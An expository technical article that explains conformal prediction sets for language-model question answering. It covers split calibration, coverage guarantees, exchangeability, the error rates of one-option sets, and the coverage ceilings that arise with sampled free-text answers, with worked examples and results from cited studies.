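# Conformal prediction sets and single-answer guarantees in language-model question answering

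## What does conformal prediction promise about a language model's answers?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for adding an error guarantee to a predictive model's output. It returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. The method works with any model, however poor, and needs no access to the model's training, but it does need a collection of questions with known answers.

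*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a question about a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. A system built on such a model could list both answers, give only one, or abstain when the model's answers vary too much. The list is a prediction set, and its coverage is the probability that it contains a correct answer. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that prediction sets are less useful when a system has to return one answer or none. Such a system needs a bound on its accepted-answer error rate, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system accepted it, and coverage does not provide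 that bound.

### Marking an answer right or wrong

Question answering has two main forms. In multiple-choice questions, the model picks from a few lettered options, and marking means comparing its letter with the correct one. In free-text questions, the model writes its own answer and can word the same fact in many ways, so marking needs a fixed test, called the correctness rule, for whether the answer matches the reference answer. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) uses the term "admission function" for a rule that returns 1 when an output is good enough and 0 otherwise.

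*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes the common ways to compare a response with a reference answer. Exact match strips and lowercases both strings and checks whether they are identical. Token F1 counts the words they have in common and combines the fraction of the response those words make up with the fraction of the reference they make up. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words common to both, and BERTScore compares their meanings using a language model's internal representations. The last three give scores, so the user must also pick a cut-off. Another option is to have a second language model judge the response.

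Every guarantee about free-text answers is a guarantee about answers that pass the chosen correctness rule, so the choice of rule matters. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question is when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model's answer is "1 October 1998" and the reference is a seven-word sentence giving only the year. The two share one word, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/7 and token F1 is 0.2. The answer fails exact match, and it fails token F1 at any cut-off above 0.2, although most readers would accept it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared such rules with human labels on 450 answers, each marked by four annotators. Model judges agreed best with the human labels. Most of the word-overlap and embedding rules used earlier agreed poorly, and the results of several changed sharply with the cut-off.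 If a lenient judge accepts false answers, 90% coverage under that judge may mean true coverage below 90%.

### Measuring uncertainty

An uncertainty score is a number given to a model's single answer that is high when the model seems unsure. For multiple-choice questions, the simplest score is one minus the largest option probability. To get the option probabilities, Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, took the log-probability the model gave each option letter as its next token (a word or piece of a word), then rescaled the values so that the probabilities of the valid options summed to one. The raw probabilities are unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave one option a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of Mariya's English medical questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right.

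Entropy, −Σ p log p, is calculated from the probabilities p of all the options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. For free text, a user can ask the model the same question several times and measure how similar the answers are. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) measures agreement as the mean similarity over pairs of answers.

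Entropy over strings is misleading for free text because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which first groups the sampled answers by meaning, placing two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. It then applies the entropy formula to the clusters, with p now the probability of a meaning. Suppose seven of ten sampled answers to the Sotorasib question mean G12C and three mean G12D. If we estimate each meaning's probability by its share of the samples, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten answers had the same meaning, it would be zero.

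Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy reached 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691, where guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy misses repeated errors, such as a common misconception the model has absorbed, because it is zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore also records the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which can in principle expose a consistent wrong answer if the model gives it low probability.

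Conformal prediction needs a nonconformity score for each pair of a question and a candidate answer. The score is high when the candidate fits the question badly according to the model. For multiple-choice questions, it is usually one minus the option's probability. A question with four options therefore has four nonconformity scores but only one uncertainty score.

### The split conformal procedure

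The original form of conformal prediction retrains the model for every possible answer to every new question, which is impractical for a large language model. Nearly all work on language models instead uses split conformal prediction, which keeps the model fixed and calibrates on separate data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The user chooses a risk level α, here the allowed probability that the prediction set misses the correct answer, and proceeds as follows.

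1. Collect a calibration set of n questions with known answers that played no part in building the model or the score.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of the true answer to each calibration question. The wrong options are ignored at this stage.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, set the threshold to infinity.
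4. For a new question, score every option and return all those at or below the threshold.

For example, suppose 19 calibration questions give these sorted scores for their true answers: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.54, 0.61, 0.69, 0.76, 0.83, 0.94. With α = 0.10, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.83. The set therefore includes any option with a probability of at least 0.17. The table shows which of a new question's four options are included at this risk level and two others.

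| Option | Probability | Score | α = 0.20 (threshold 0.69) | α = 0.10 (threshold 0.83) | α = 0.05 (threshold 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.48 | in | in | in |
| B | 0.28 | 0.72 | out | in | in |
| C | 0.13 | 0.87 | out | out | in |
| D | 0.07 | 0.93 | out | out | in |

The user gets a set of one option at 80% coverage, two at 90%, and all four at 95%. Nineteen calibration questions cannot support a stricter guarantee than 95%. At 96%, k would be 20, one more than the number of calibration scores, and every question would get all four options regardless of the probabilities the model assigned them. A set can also be empty. At α = 0.20, an option needs a probability of at least 0.31 to be included, so no option qualifies if all four have probabilities near 0.25.

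This procedure is a hypothesis test. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, gives an equivalent version using p-values. An option's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own, plus one, divided by n + 1. The set keeps every option whose p-value exceeds α. Option B has three calibration scores above its own, so its p-value is 4/20 = 0.20. The set therefore includes B at α = 0.10 and excludes it at α = 0.20, as in the table.

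Free-text questions have no fixed list of options to score, so the usual approach is to sample a pool of answers from the model and treat those as the candidates. Coverage then means that the prediction set contains at least one answer that the correctness rule accepts, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes it for its own method. The sampled pool may contain no such answer, and the basic procedure doesn't account for that.

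### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof compares ranks and does not depend on how good the model is. The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and the score of the true answer to the new question is Sₙ₊₁. This last score exists, but nobody can identify it in practice because the true answer is unknown. By step 4, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score.

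If we add Sₙ₊₁ to the sorted calibration scores, we get a list of n + 1 scores. Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is at or below the k-th smallest score in this longer list. If Sₙ₊₁ is above the k-th smallest score in the longer list, removing it leaves the first k scores unchanged, so it is also above the k-th smallest calibration score. If Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the k-th smallest score in the longer list, removing it either leaves the k-th smallest score unchanged or raises it, so Sₙ₊₁ is also at or below the k-th smallest calibration score. Coverage therefore depends on the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among the n + 1 scores.

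This is where exchangeability enters. It is the assumption that the calibration questions and the new question could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. If that holds, and the same scoring function applies to all of them, nothing distinguishes the new question's score from the rest, and it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The chance that it lands in one of the first k places is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up,

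P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, 18 of the 20 possible places for the new score lead to coverage, so the coverage is exactly 90%. Tied scores can only raise it. Without ties, the coverage is exactly k/(n+1), and rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1), so it stays below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). The "+1" in the formula counts the new question.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the option probabilities are inaccurate. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) consider the extreme case of scores that are pure random noise. The sets still reach their target coverage because they contain a large enough random selection of the labels. A bad model therefore gives the user larger sets with more wrong options.

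The argument requires that the scoring function treat the calibration questions and the new question alike. A model scored on its own training questions would do better on them than on new ones, so the threshold would be too low. A subtler version of the mistake, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, is to calibrate two models on the same data and keep whichever made the smaller errors on those data. The coverage guarantee no longer holds for the chosen model. Choosing a prompt by its accuracy on the calibration questions carries the same risk. When rescaling the option probabilities, Mariya avoided the problem by splitting each benchmark into 25% of the questions for fitting the rescaling, 25% for calibration and 50% for testing.

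### Exchangeable does not mean independent

Most statistical guarantees assume independent sampling from one distribution (i.i.d. sampling). Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, requiring only that every order of the data be equally likely. Exchangeable draws always share one distribution, but they may depend on each other, as in drawing without replacement. If an exam board shuffles a fixed bank of 100 questions and deals out 20, each question dealt changes what can come next, so the draws are dependent. Every order is still equally likely, so 19 of those questions can be used to calibrate for the twentieth.

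Most academic tests of conformal prediction split a benchmark at random, which makes the questions exchangeable by construction. Mariya tested 24 settings, combining two models, two benchmarks, raw and rescaled probabilities, and three risk levels, over 100 random splits. Coverage came within 0.006 of its target in every setting. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, ran the same kind of test with LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and reached 90% coverage in all of them. These results confirm that the procedure works as the theorem predicts, but they are weak evidence about coverage when users ask other kinds of questions.

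Kumar and colleagues also deliberately violated the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. With thresholds from high-school computer science, coverage on business ethics fell to about 83%, against a target of 90%. Coverage stayed closer to the target between closely related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. The theorem predicts neither result because it applies only when exchangeability holds.

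Grouped data cause a less visible failure. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) considers observations that come in groups, such as pupils within schools, where members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Reading-comprehension questions about the same document probably form such a group. If 500 calibration questions come from ten documents and the new question comes from an eleventh, swapping the new question with a calibration question changes the pattern of which questions share a document, so the rank argument no longer applies.

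### An average over calibration sets and questions

This coverage is marginal, meaning the 90% is an average over the random draw of both the calibration questions and the user's next question.

A user calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, whose coverage can differ considerably from the average over calibration sets. For independent draws and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of a threshold's long-run coverage. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), mean 1 − α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). With the 19 questions of the example and α = 0.10, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve yields a threshold whose true coverage is below 80%. Kumar and colleagues had as few as 50 calibration questions for some subjects, which corresponds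 to a standard deviation of about 4 points, and they warn that single trials may miss the target. With 1,000 questions, which Campos and colleagues consider reasonable for most purposes, the standard deviation is just under 1 point.

This refinement requires the distribution of the calibration scores to approach the true distribution of scores as more are collected. Independent draws ensure this, but exchangeability alone does not. The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability.

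The coverage guarantee is an average over questions, however much calibration data is used. Suppose that 80% of a medical system's questions are routine and its sets cover 97.5% of those, while the remaining 20% concern rare diseases and its sets cover 60%. Overall coverage is 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90, the promised level, but a doctor who asks only about rare diseases finds the right answer missing 40% of the time. Calibrating separately within each category extends the guarantee to each one, provided that the user can name the categories in advance and each has enough calibration questions. Campos and colleagues note that 90% coverage for every individual question cannot be guaranteed in general without further assumptions about the data.

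## Why does a set with a coverage guarantee contain so many wrong options?

A coverage guarantee limits how often prediction sets miss the correct answer, but not how many wrong answers they contain. As *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth, 2024) points out, a system that returns every possible answer to every question never misses, but its sets are useless. A system could even ignore the questions and have exactly 90% coverage, by returning all four options on a random 90% of questions and an empty set on the rest.

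The sets contain wrong options because calibration uses only the scores of the true answers. A threshold loose enough to admit about 90% of those answers, including some that the model scored low, also admits any wrong option with an equally low score.

When each question has exactly one correct option, the number of wrong options is easy to calculate. A set's size is its number of wrong options, plus one if it contains the correct answer. Averaging over questions gives

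mean number of wrong options = mean set size − coverage.

At 90% coverage, a set contains 0.9 correct options on average, so sets that average 2.5 options contain an average of 1.6 wrong ones. The user chooses the coverage, but the mean size depends on the model, the score and the questions. Dhillon and colleagues show how to estimate the expected size, with an interval, from a single labelled dataset. A company could then tell customers what average set size to expect before they buy the system.

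### How often is a one-option set wrong?

A user will probably read a one-option set as the system's answer and, if the coverage target is 90%, may assume that it is right 90% of the time. Coverage does not guarantee this. Suppose the system answers 1,000 four-option questions. It gives one-option sets for 500 of them, and 80% of those are right. For the other 500 it gives all four options, so its sets contain the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 questions and meet the target.

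| Type of set | Questions | Sets with the correct answer | Sets without it | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| All four options | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,600 |

Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but 20% of the one-option sets are wrong. Sets that include every option always contain the right answer, so they raise average coverage without helping anyone choose an answer. All 100 misses are in the one-option sets, which look the most useful.

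Coverage does give a weak bound on these errors. A wrong one-option set is a miss, and misses have a total probability of at most α, so

P(one option and wrong) ≤ α.

Dividing both sides by the probability of a one-option set gives

P(wrong, given one option) ≤ α / P(one option).

In the example, the bound is 0.10/0.50 = 20%, which equals the error rate of the one-option sets, so coverage alone cannot give a tighter bound. If only a quarter of the sets have one option, the bound rises to 40%. If a tenth or fewer do, the bound is 100% or more and rules nothing out.

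### A study of Arabic and English medical questions

Mariya's study, published in November 2026, shows how large the sets can be with small models. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a version of Llama 2 extended for Arabic. Both ran in 4-bit precision, which saves memory. The English data were 2,816 four-option questions from the MedMCQA benchmark. The Arabic data were 4,927 questions from MedAraBench, about four-fifths with four options and nearly all the others with five.

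The table gives averages over 100 random splits at a 90% target, using the rescaled option probabilities. Measured coverage was between 90.0% and 90.5%. Subtracting it from the mean set size gives the mean number of wrong options per set.

| Model and language | Accuracy of top answer | Mean set size | Share of all options | Wrong options per set | One-option sets | All-option sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
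| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 2.51 | 63% | 1.6 | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 3.26 | 78% | 2.4 | 4.9% | 39.6% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 3.44 | 86% | 2.5 | 1.1% | 55.3% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 3.68 | 89% | 2.8 | 0.2% | 66.6% |

Random selection would have to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. The Arabic sets from Jais contained 89%, so the model's probabilities were barely more useful than random selection for ruling options out. Two-thirds of those sets contained every option. Such a set doesn't help a reader or a program that removes unlikely options and asks the model again, as in *Prune 'n Predict* (2025).

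Raw probabilities gave almost the same mean set sizes but more sets with one option and, for Qwen, more with all four. In English, 30.3% of Qwen's sets had one option and 33.1% had all four. In Arabic, the shares were 13.0% and 51.7%.

Mariya also checked how often Qwen's one-option sets were right, in a separate analysis at the same 90% target. The next table compares the measured error rates with the bound α / P(one option).

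| Qwen setting | One-option sets that were right | One-option sets that were wrong | Bound from coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, raw | 83.8% | 16.2% | 33% |
| English, rescaled | 86.7% | 13.3% | 43% |
| Arabic, raw | 70.8% | 29.2% | 77% |
| Arabic, rescaled | 78.1% | 21.9% | none |

In all four settings, one-option sets were right less than 90% of the time. Their accuracy was still well above the minimum implied by the coverage guarantee, because many of the sets that missed the correct answer had two or three options. A user who knew only the guarantee could not have known this. For the rescaled Arabic probabilities, one-option sets were so rare that all of them could have been wrong without violating the guarantee.

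Raising the coverage target adds many more wrong options than correct ones. With Qwen's rescaled English probabilities, raising the target from 80% to 90% increased the mean set size from 1.85 to 2.51, adding five or six wrong options for each extra correct answer. Going from 90% to 95% increased it to 2.96, adding about eight wrong options for each extra correct answer. The correct answers added at higher targets are the ones to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, so a threshold loose enough to include them also admits many wrong options on other questions.

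A simpler way to find trustworthy answers is to rank the questions by the gap between the model's top two options and answer only those with the largest gaps. Qwen got 9.8% wrong on the 20% of English questions with the largest gaps, compared with 43.9% on all English questions. In Arabic, its error rate fell only from 57.0% to 35.4%. Jais improved less, and still got 44.8% wrong in English and 54.3% in Arabic.

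The study covers only two small models, with one prompt each. The English and Arabic questions differ in subject, level and number of options, so Mariya does not attribute the gap between them to language. Jais chose option C for 59.6% of the Arabic questions, although C was correct for only 23.7%. Counting only Latin letters as answers halved that share but barely changed accuracy, so the preference for C alone does not explain the weak results.

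### Do stronger models give smaller sets?

Earlier studies had linked set size to accuracy. In the 2023 experiments by Kumar and colleagues, LLaMA-13B produced its largest sets on hard subjects such as formal logic and college chemistry, and smaller ones on easy subjects such as marketing. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which covered nine open-source models or model families on five tasks, found that questions with smaller sets were generally answered more accurately, although a model was sometimes right even when its set was as large as possible. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reported that better models reached the same coverage with smaller sets.

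Kumar and colleagues also reported that one-option sets contained the correct answer close to 90% of the time in most of their 16 subjects, a more encouraging result than Mariya's. LLaMA-13B's raw probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by only 1 to 7 percentage points on average, depending on the subject. For Qwen's raw probabilities, Mariya measured gaps of 39 points in English and 49 in Arabic. Unreliable probabilities may explain part of the difference between the two results, but not all of it, because Qwen's one-option sets still fell short after rescaling. Neither result follows from the coverage theorem, so a developer has to measure the accuracy of one-option sets for each system.

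In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested larger models at a 90% coverage target on two collections of medical questions: MedQA, which draws on professional licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. The results below are for MedQA when the models answered without written reasoning or worked examples, using the usual score of one minus the option's probability.

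| Model | Accuracy of top answer | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 2.32 |
| phi-4 | 69.1% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 2.54 |

GPT-4.1's sets are much smaller than Qwen's or Jais's, but they still contain about one wrong option each if coverage was at the 90% target. Its top answer alone would be right 82% of the time. Reaching 90% takes almost one more option per question, and only about one in twelve of these added options is correct.

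Accuracy does not guarantee small sets either. On AMBOSS, asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%, but also raised the mean set size from 2.41 to 5.11, out of an average of fewer than six options. GPT-4o's sets contained every option. This is probably because a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter after writing out its reasoning. If the correct answer then gets almost no probability on more than 10% of calibration questions, the threshold rises to 1 and every option is included. For sets to be small, the model must still give the correct answer a noticeable probability when its top choice is wrong.

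A mean set size close to one can also be a warning sign, and it is hard to interpret without the measured coverage. For Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, Machcha and colleagues report an accuracy of 17.3% on AMBOSS and exactly one option per set. If each set held only the model's top answer, coverage would equal accuracy and fall far short of 90%, so something probably went wrong in extracting the probabilities.

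This evidence also does not include the strongest models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Machcha and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release the log-probabilities the method needs.

### What if the model is more accurate than the target?

When the model's accuracy exceeds the coverage target, the sets can become too small. If no scores are tied, the calibrated threshold discards enough correct answers to bring coverage down to just above the target, even if the model's top answer alone would give higher coverage.

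Suppose the top answer is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and the user asks for 90% coverage. If the model is confident enough, an option needs a probability above 0.5 to qualify, so no set can have two options. To bring coverage down to 900 questions, the threshold excludes 50 correct top answers and leaves those sets empty. Suppose it also excludes 30 of the 50 wrong top answers. The user then gets 80 empty sets and 920 one-option sets, of which only 20, or 2.2%, are wrong. A user who expected one answer in ten to be wrong would trust these answers too little.

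An empty set means that no option met the threshold, although one of them must be correct. A developer can avoid empty sets by choosing a smaller α, or by adding the top answer whenever a set would be empty. Adding an option never lowers coverage. In this example, adding the top answer would produce 1,000 one-option sets, 95% of them right. If every set has exactly one option, the bound α / P(one option) equals α, so coverage does limit the error rate of single answers.

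### Accepting only one-option sets

A developer can also use conformal prediction to give one answer or abstain, by accepting one-option sets and rejecting all others. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) analyses this rule for problems with two possible labels and distinguishes two reasons for rejection. An empty set means neither label fits, which may happen when the input is unlike the calibration data. A set with both labels means the system cannot tell them apart.

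Their main result improves on the bound above by subtracting the empty sets. An empty set always misses and a two-label set never does, so every remaining miss is a wrong one-option set. If the overall probability of a miss is exactly α, then

P(wrong, given one option) = (α − P(empty)) / P(one option).

With four options, sets of two or three can also omit the correct answer, so the right-hand side becomes an upper limit. In the example with 80 empty sets, the right-hand side is (0.10 − 0.08)/0.92, or 2.2%, which matches the count. The developer can estimate both probabilities by counting sets on new questions, without knowing the correct answers.

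The formula needs an adjustment for split conformal prediction, because one calibrated threshold can miss more often than α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticise earlier work for ignoring this. Their remedy is to run the procedure at a stricter risk level,

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of calibration questions and δ is the allowed probability that those questions were misleading. With 500 questions and δ = 0.05, a developer who wants at most 10% misses would run the procedure at about 4.5%. With 95% confidence over the draw of calibration questions, the true miss rate is then at most 10%, so 10% belongs in the numerator of the bound. The paper puts the stricter level there instead, which its derivation does not justify.

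With this approach, developers can find the error rate that results from a risk level, but they cannot set that error rate directly. They have to try several levels and see how many questions each one rejects, and some combinations of error rate and rejection rate may be impossible. On a data set of 1,055 chemicals, a simple nearest-neighbour method never produced one-option sets for more than about 40% of cases, so the system rejected at least roughly 60% at every risk level.

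*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) presents a more general method. The user defines which sets are informative, such as those with one option, and the method controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected sets that omit the correct answer. This addresses the problem in the 1,000-question example, where coverage was correct over all the sets but too low among the informative ones.

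### Can a better score remove wrong options?

The coverage guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, so developers can look for one that excludes more wrong options. Dhillon and colleagues note that the usual score would already give the smallest possible sets on average if a model's probabilities were exactly right. Because real probabilities are not, a different score may give somewhat smaller sets.

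Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that minimising set size can work badly when the only constraint is average coverage. The easiest way to shrink the sets is to let them miss the correct answer on hard questions, where any of several options could be right and covering the answer would take a large set. They recommend aiming for equal coverage on every kind of question instead. The adaptive prediction sets (APS) score is one score designed for this. It adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the candidate. If four options have probabilities of 0.52, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.07, their APS scores are 0.52, 0.80, 0.93 and 1.00.

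APS can produce much larger sets. For GPT-4.1 on MedQA, it raised the mean size from 1.94 to 4.55 out of five options, probably because the model is so confident. If the most likely option has a probability of 0.999, all the APS scores lie between 0.999 and 1, so a threshold close to 1 includes nearly every option.

Newer methods have made the sets modestly smaller. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Its method reduced the mean set size by between 3% and 7% compared with ordinary conformal prediction, including from 2.56 to 2.39 options for LLaMA 3B and from 2.07 to 1.94 for Qwen 7B. At a 95% coverage target, its sets for high-school computer science still contained an average of 3.80 of the four options.

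*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method designed to produce one-option sets. Its score balances the average set size against the probability that a set doesn't have exactly one option. In the paper's experiments, the method often greatly reduced the share of such sets, for example by 20%, while the average size rose only slightly. In the 1,000-question example, a 20% cut would leave 400 all-option sets and raise the number of one-option sets from 500 to 600. The bound on the error rate of one-option sets would fall from 20% to 16.7%. Their real error rate could rise or fall, since the 100 new one-option sets would come from questions on which the model was less sure.

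### Limiting the number of wrong options

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coverage guarantee with a limit on wrong members. Its motivating example is drug discovery, in which a program searches millions of molecules for ones with a desired property and a laboratory tests each candidate. One effective drug may be enough, while every wrong candidate uses up money and time. If no molecule is effective, the best set is empty.

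They offer two guarantees, and the user chooses the limit k:

- The expected number of wrong candidates in a set is at most k.
- The probability that a set contains more than k wrong candidates is at most δ.

The method aims to include as many correct candidates as possible within the chosen limit. It ranks the candidates by estimated probability and adds them to the set one at a time. After each addition, a neural network that takes the whole set as input predicts how many members are wrong, or the probability that more than k are. The method stops when this prediction passes a threshold. It sets the threshold using calibration data, so the limit holds even if the network predicts poorly. Like the coverage guarantee, both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets and questions.

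Limiting the average number of wrong options means that coverage is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the user of the 1,000-question system allows 0.5 wrong options per set on average, or 500 in total. The one-option sets contain 100 of these, which leaves 400 for the other 500 questions. If the model does no better than chance on those questions, their sets will include three wrong options for each correct answer on average. They can therefore include only about 133 correct answers, and coverage falls from 90% to about 53%.

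Limiting wrong options also does not guarantee that an individual answer is reliable. Fisch and colleagues compare a limit near zero to abstention, because the system then returns an empty set when it is unsure. The limit still applies to wrong answers per question asked, not per answer given. If a system gives at most one answer per question and its limit is 0.1, up to 10% of all questions may get a wrong answer. If it answers only 20% of the questions, up to half of its answers could be wrong. As with one-option sets, this bound is the limit divided by the share of questions answered.

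### Set size as a measure of information

Large sets may still be somewhat useful when they do not help a user choose an answer. Zhang and Bates argue in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) that a reduction in average set size measures how much a system has learned from additional information.

A prediction set's loss can be defined as its number of options, plus a penalty of 1/λ if it misses the correct answer. Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means a larger penalty. Adding an option with true probability p increases the size by 1 and reduces the expected penalty by p/λ, so it is worthwhile when p is at least λ. The set with the lowest expected loss therefore contains every option with a true probability of at least λ. Conformal prediction with the ordinary probability score uses the same rule, except that it finds the cut-off by calibration and has to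 rely on the model's estimated probabilities.

With the best possible set, an option with probability p adds either 1 or p/λ to the expected loss, whichever is smaller. Averaged over λ from 0 to 1, that contribution is p − p ln p. Summing over the options gives 1 − Σ p ln p, which is one plus the entropy. The one stays the same when new information arrives, so the average reduction in loss equals the reduction in entropy, the standard measure of information gained.

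A real conformal system uses one calibrated cut-off rather than an average over all cut-offs. Zhang and Bates prove that the reduction in its mean set size lies between two of these information measures, one at the cut-off before the new information and one at the cut-off after. Their bounds also include terms for errors in the model's probabilities and for limited calibration data.

An experiment by Machcha and colleagues may illustrate this, although they did not design it to. They used a language model to remove the most important fact from each medical question. On MedQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 69.1%, and its mean set size rose by about 0.7 options, from 1.94 to 2.65.

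Zhang and Bates tested their theory on 11 synthetic, image and tabular data sets, none of which involved language-model question answering. On the real data they could not observe the true probabilities and used the model's estimates instead, so they describe those results as corroboration rather than a strict test. The theory also concerns average set sizes. It supports using set size to compare models, prompts or sources of information, but it gives no error rate for the answer in a particular one-option set.

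## What happens when the answers are free text?

Nobody can score every string a language model could write, so the candidate answers to a free-text question are sampled from the model. The prediction set can contain only these samples. If none of them passes the correctness rule, no threshold can put a correct answer in the set.

### The ceiling on coverage

Suppose the system draws M samples per question, and call a question reachable if at least one of its samples is acceptable. A prediction set covers a question only if the question is reachable and the threshold lets an acceptable sample through. Therefore

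coverage = P(reachable) × P(the set keeps an acceptable sample, given reachable).

The second factor is at most 1, so coverage cannot exceed the share of reachable questions. If 85% of questions are reachable and the user asks for 90% coverage, the system will miss that target even if it returns every sample it draws. To reach 80% coverage, it has to keep an acceptable sample on 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, of the reachable questions.

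This ceiling is consistent with the coverage theorem. An unreachable calibration question gets an infinite nonconformity score, because no threshold could include its correct answer. If 15% of the calibration scores are infinite and the user allows only 10% misses, the threshold is infinite. The theorem then guarantees coverage for the set of all possible strings, but the system can return only its M samples. When the target is above the ceiling, the system therefore returns all M samples, including any wrong ones.

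*Beyond Surface Statistics* keeps unreachable questions in the calibration set in this way. It derives the lowest achievable risk level (the allowed probability that a set contains no acceptable answer) as m/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration questions and m is the number that are unreachable. If 150 of 1,000 questions are unreachable, this is just under 15.0%. Strictly, a finite threshold requires a risk level of at least (m+1)/(n+1), or about 15.1%.

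Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is acceptable, but only for questions the model sometimes gets right. *Conformal Language Modeling* illustrates this with a simplified case in which every sample is acceptable with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all M samples fail is (1−p)^M, so when p = 0.3, seven samples are needed to bring that chance below 10%. Real questions differ in p, and for some it is practically zero. Suppose p is 0.4 for 85% of questions and zero for the rest. Ten samples would include an acceptable answer for 84.5% of the questions, and a thousand samples would do so for 85%.

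### How high is the ceiling in practice?

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) measured the ceiling for three small models on six question-answering benchmarks totaling 2,104 questions. Azizi calls the share of reachable questions "matchability". For each question, the model wrote five clarified versions and answered each ten times. The system then grouped the 50 answers by meaning, so the set sizes below count distinct meanings. The coverage target was 90%, and the table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

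| Benchmark | Reachable questions | Coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Across the three models, the ceiling was below 90% in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In 15 of those 16, coverage equalled the ceiling to three decimal places, so the sets missed the target even though they kept every acceptable answer the models produced. The lowest ceiling was 20.7%, for Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. Each test set had about 60 to 150 questions, so individual figures could be off by several percentage points.

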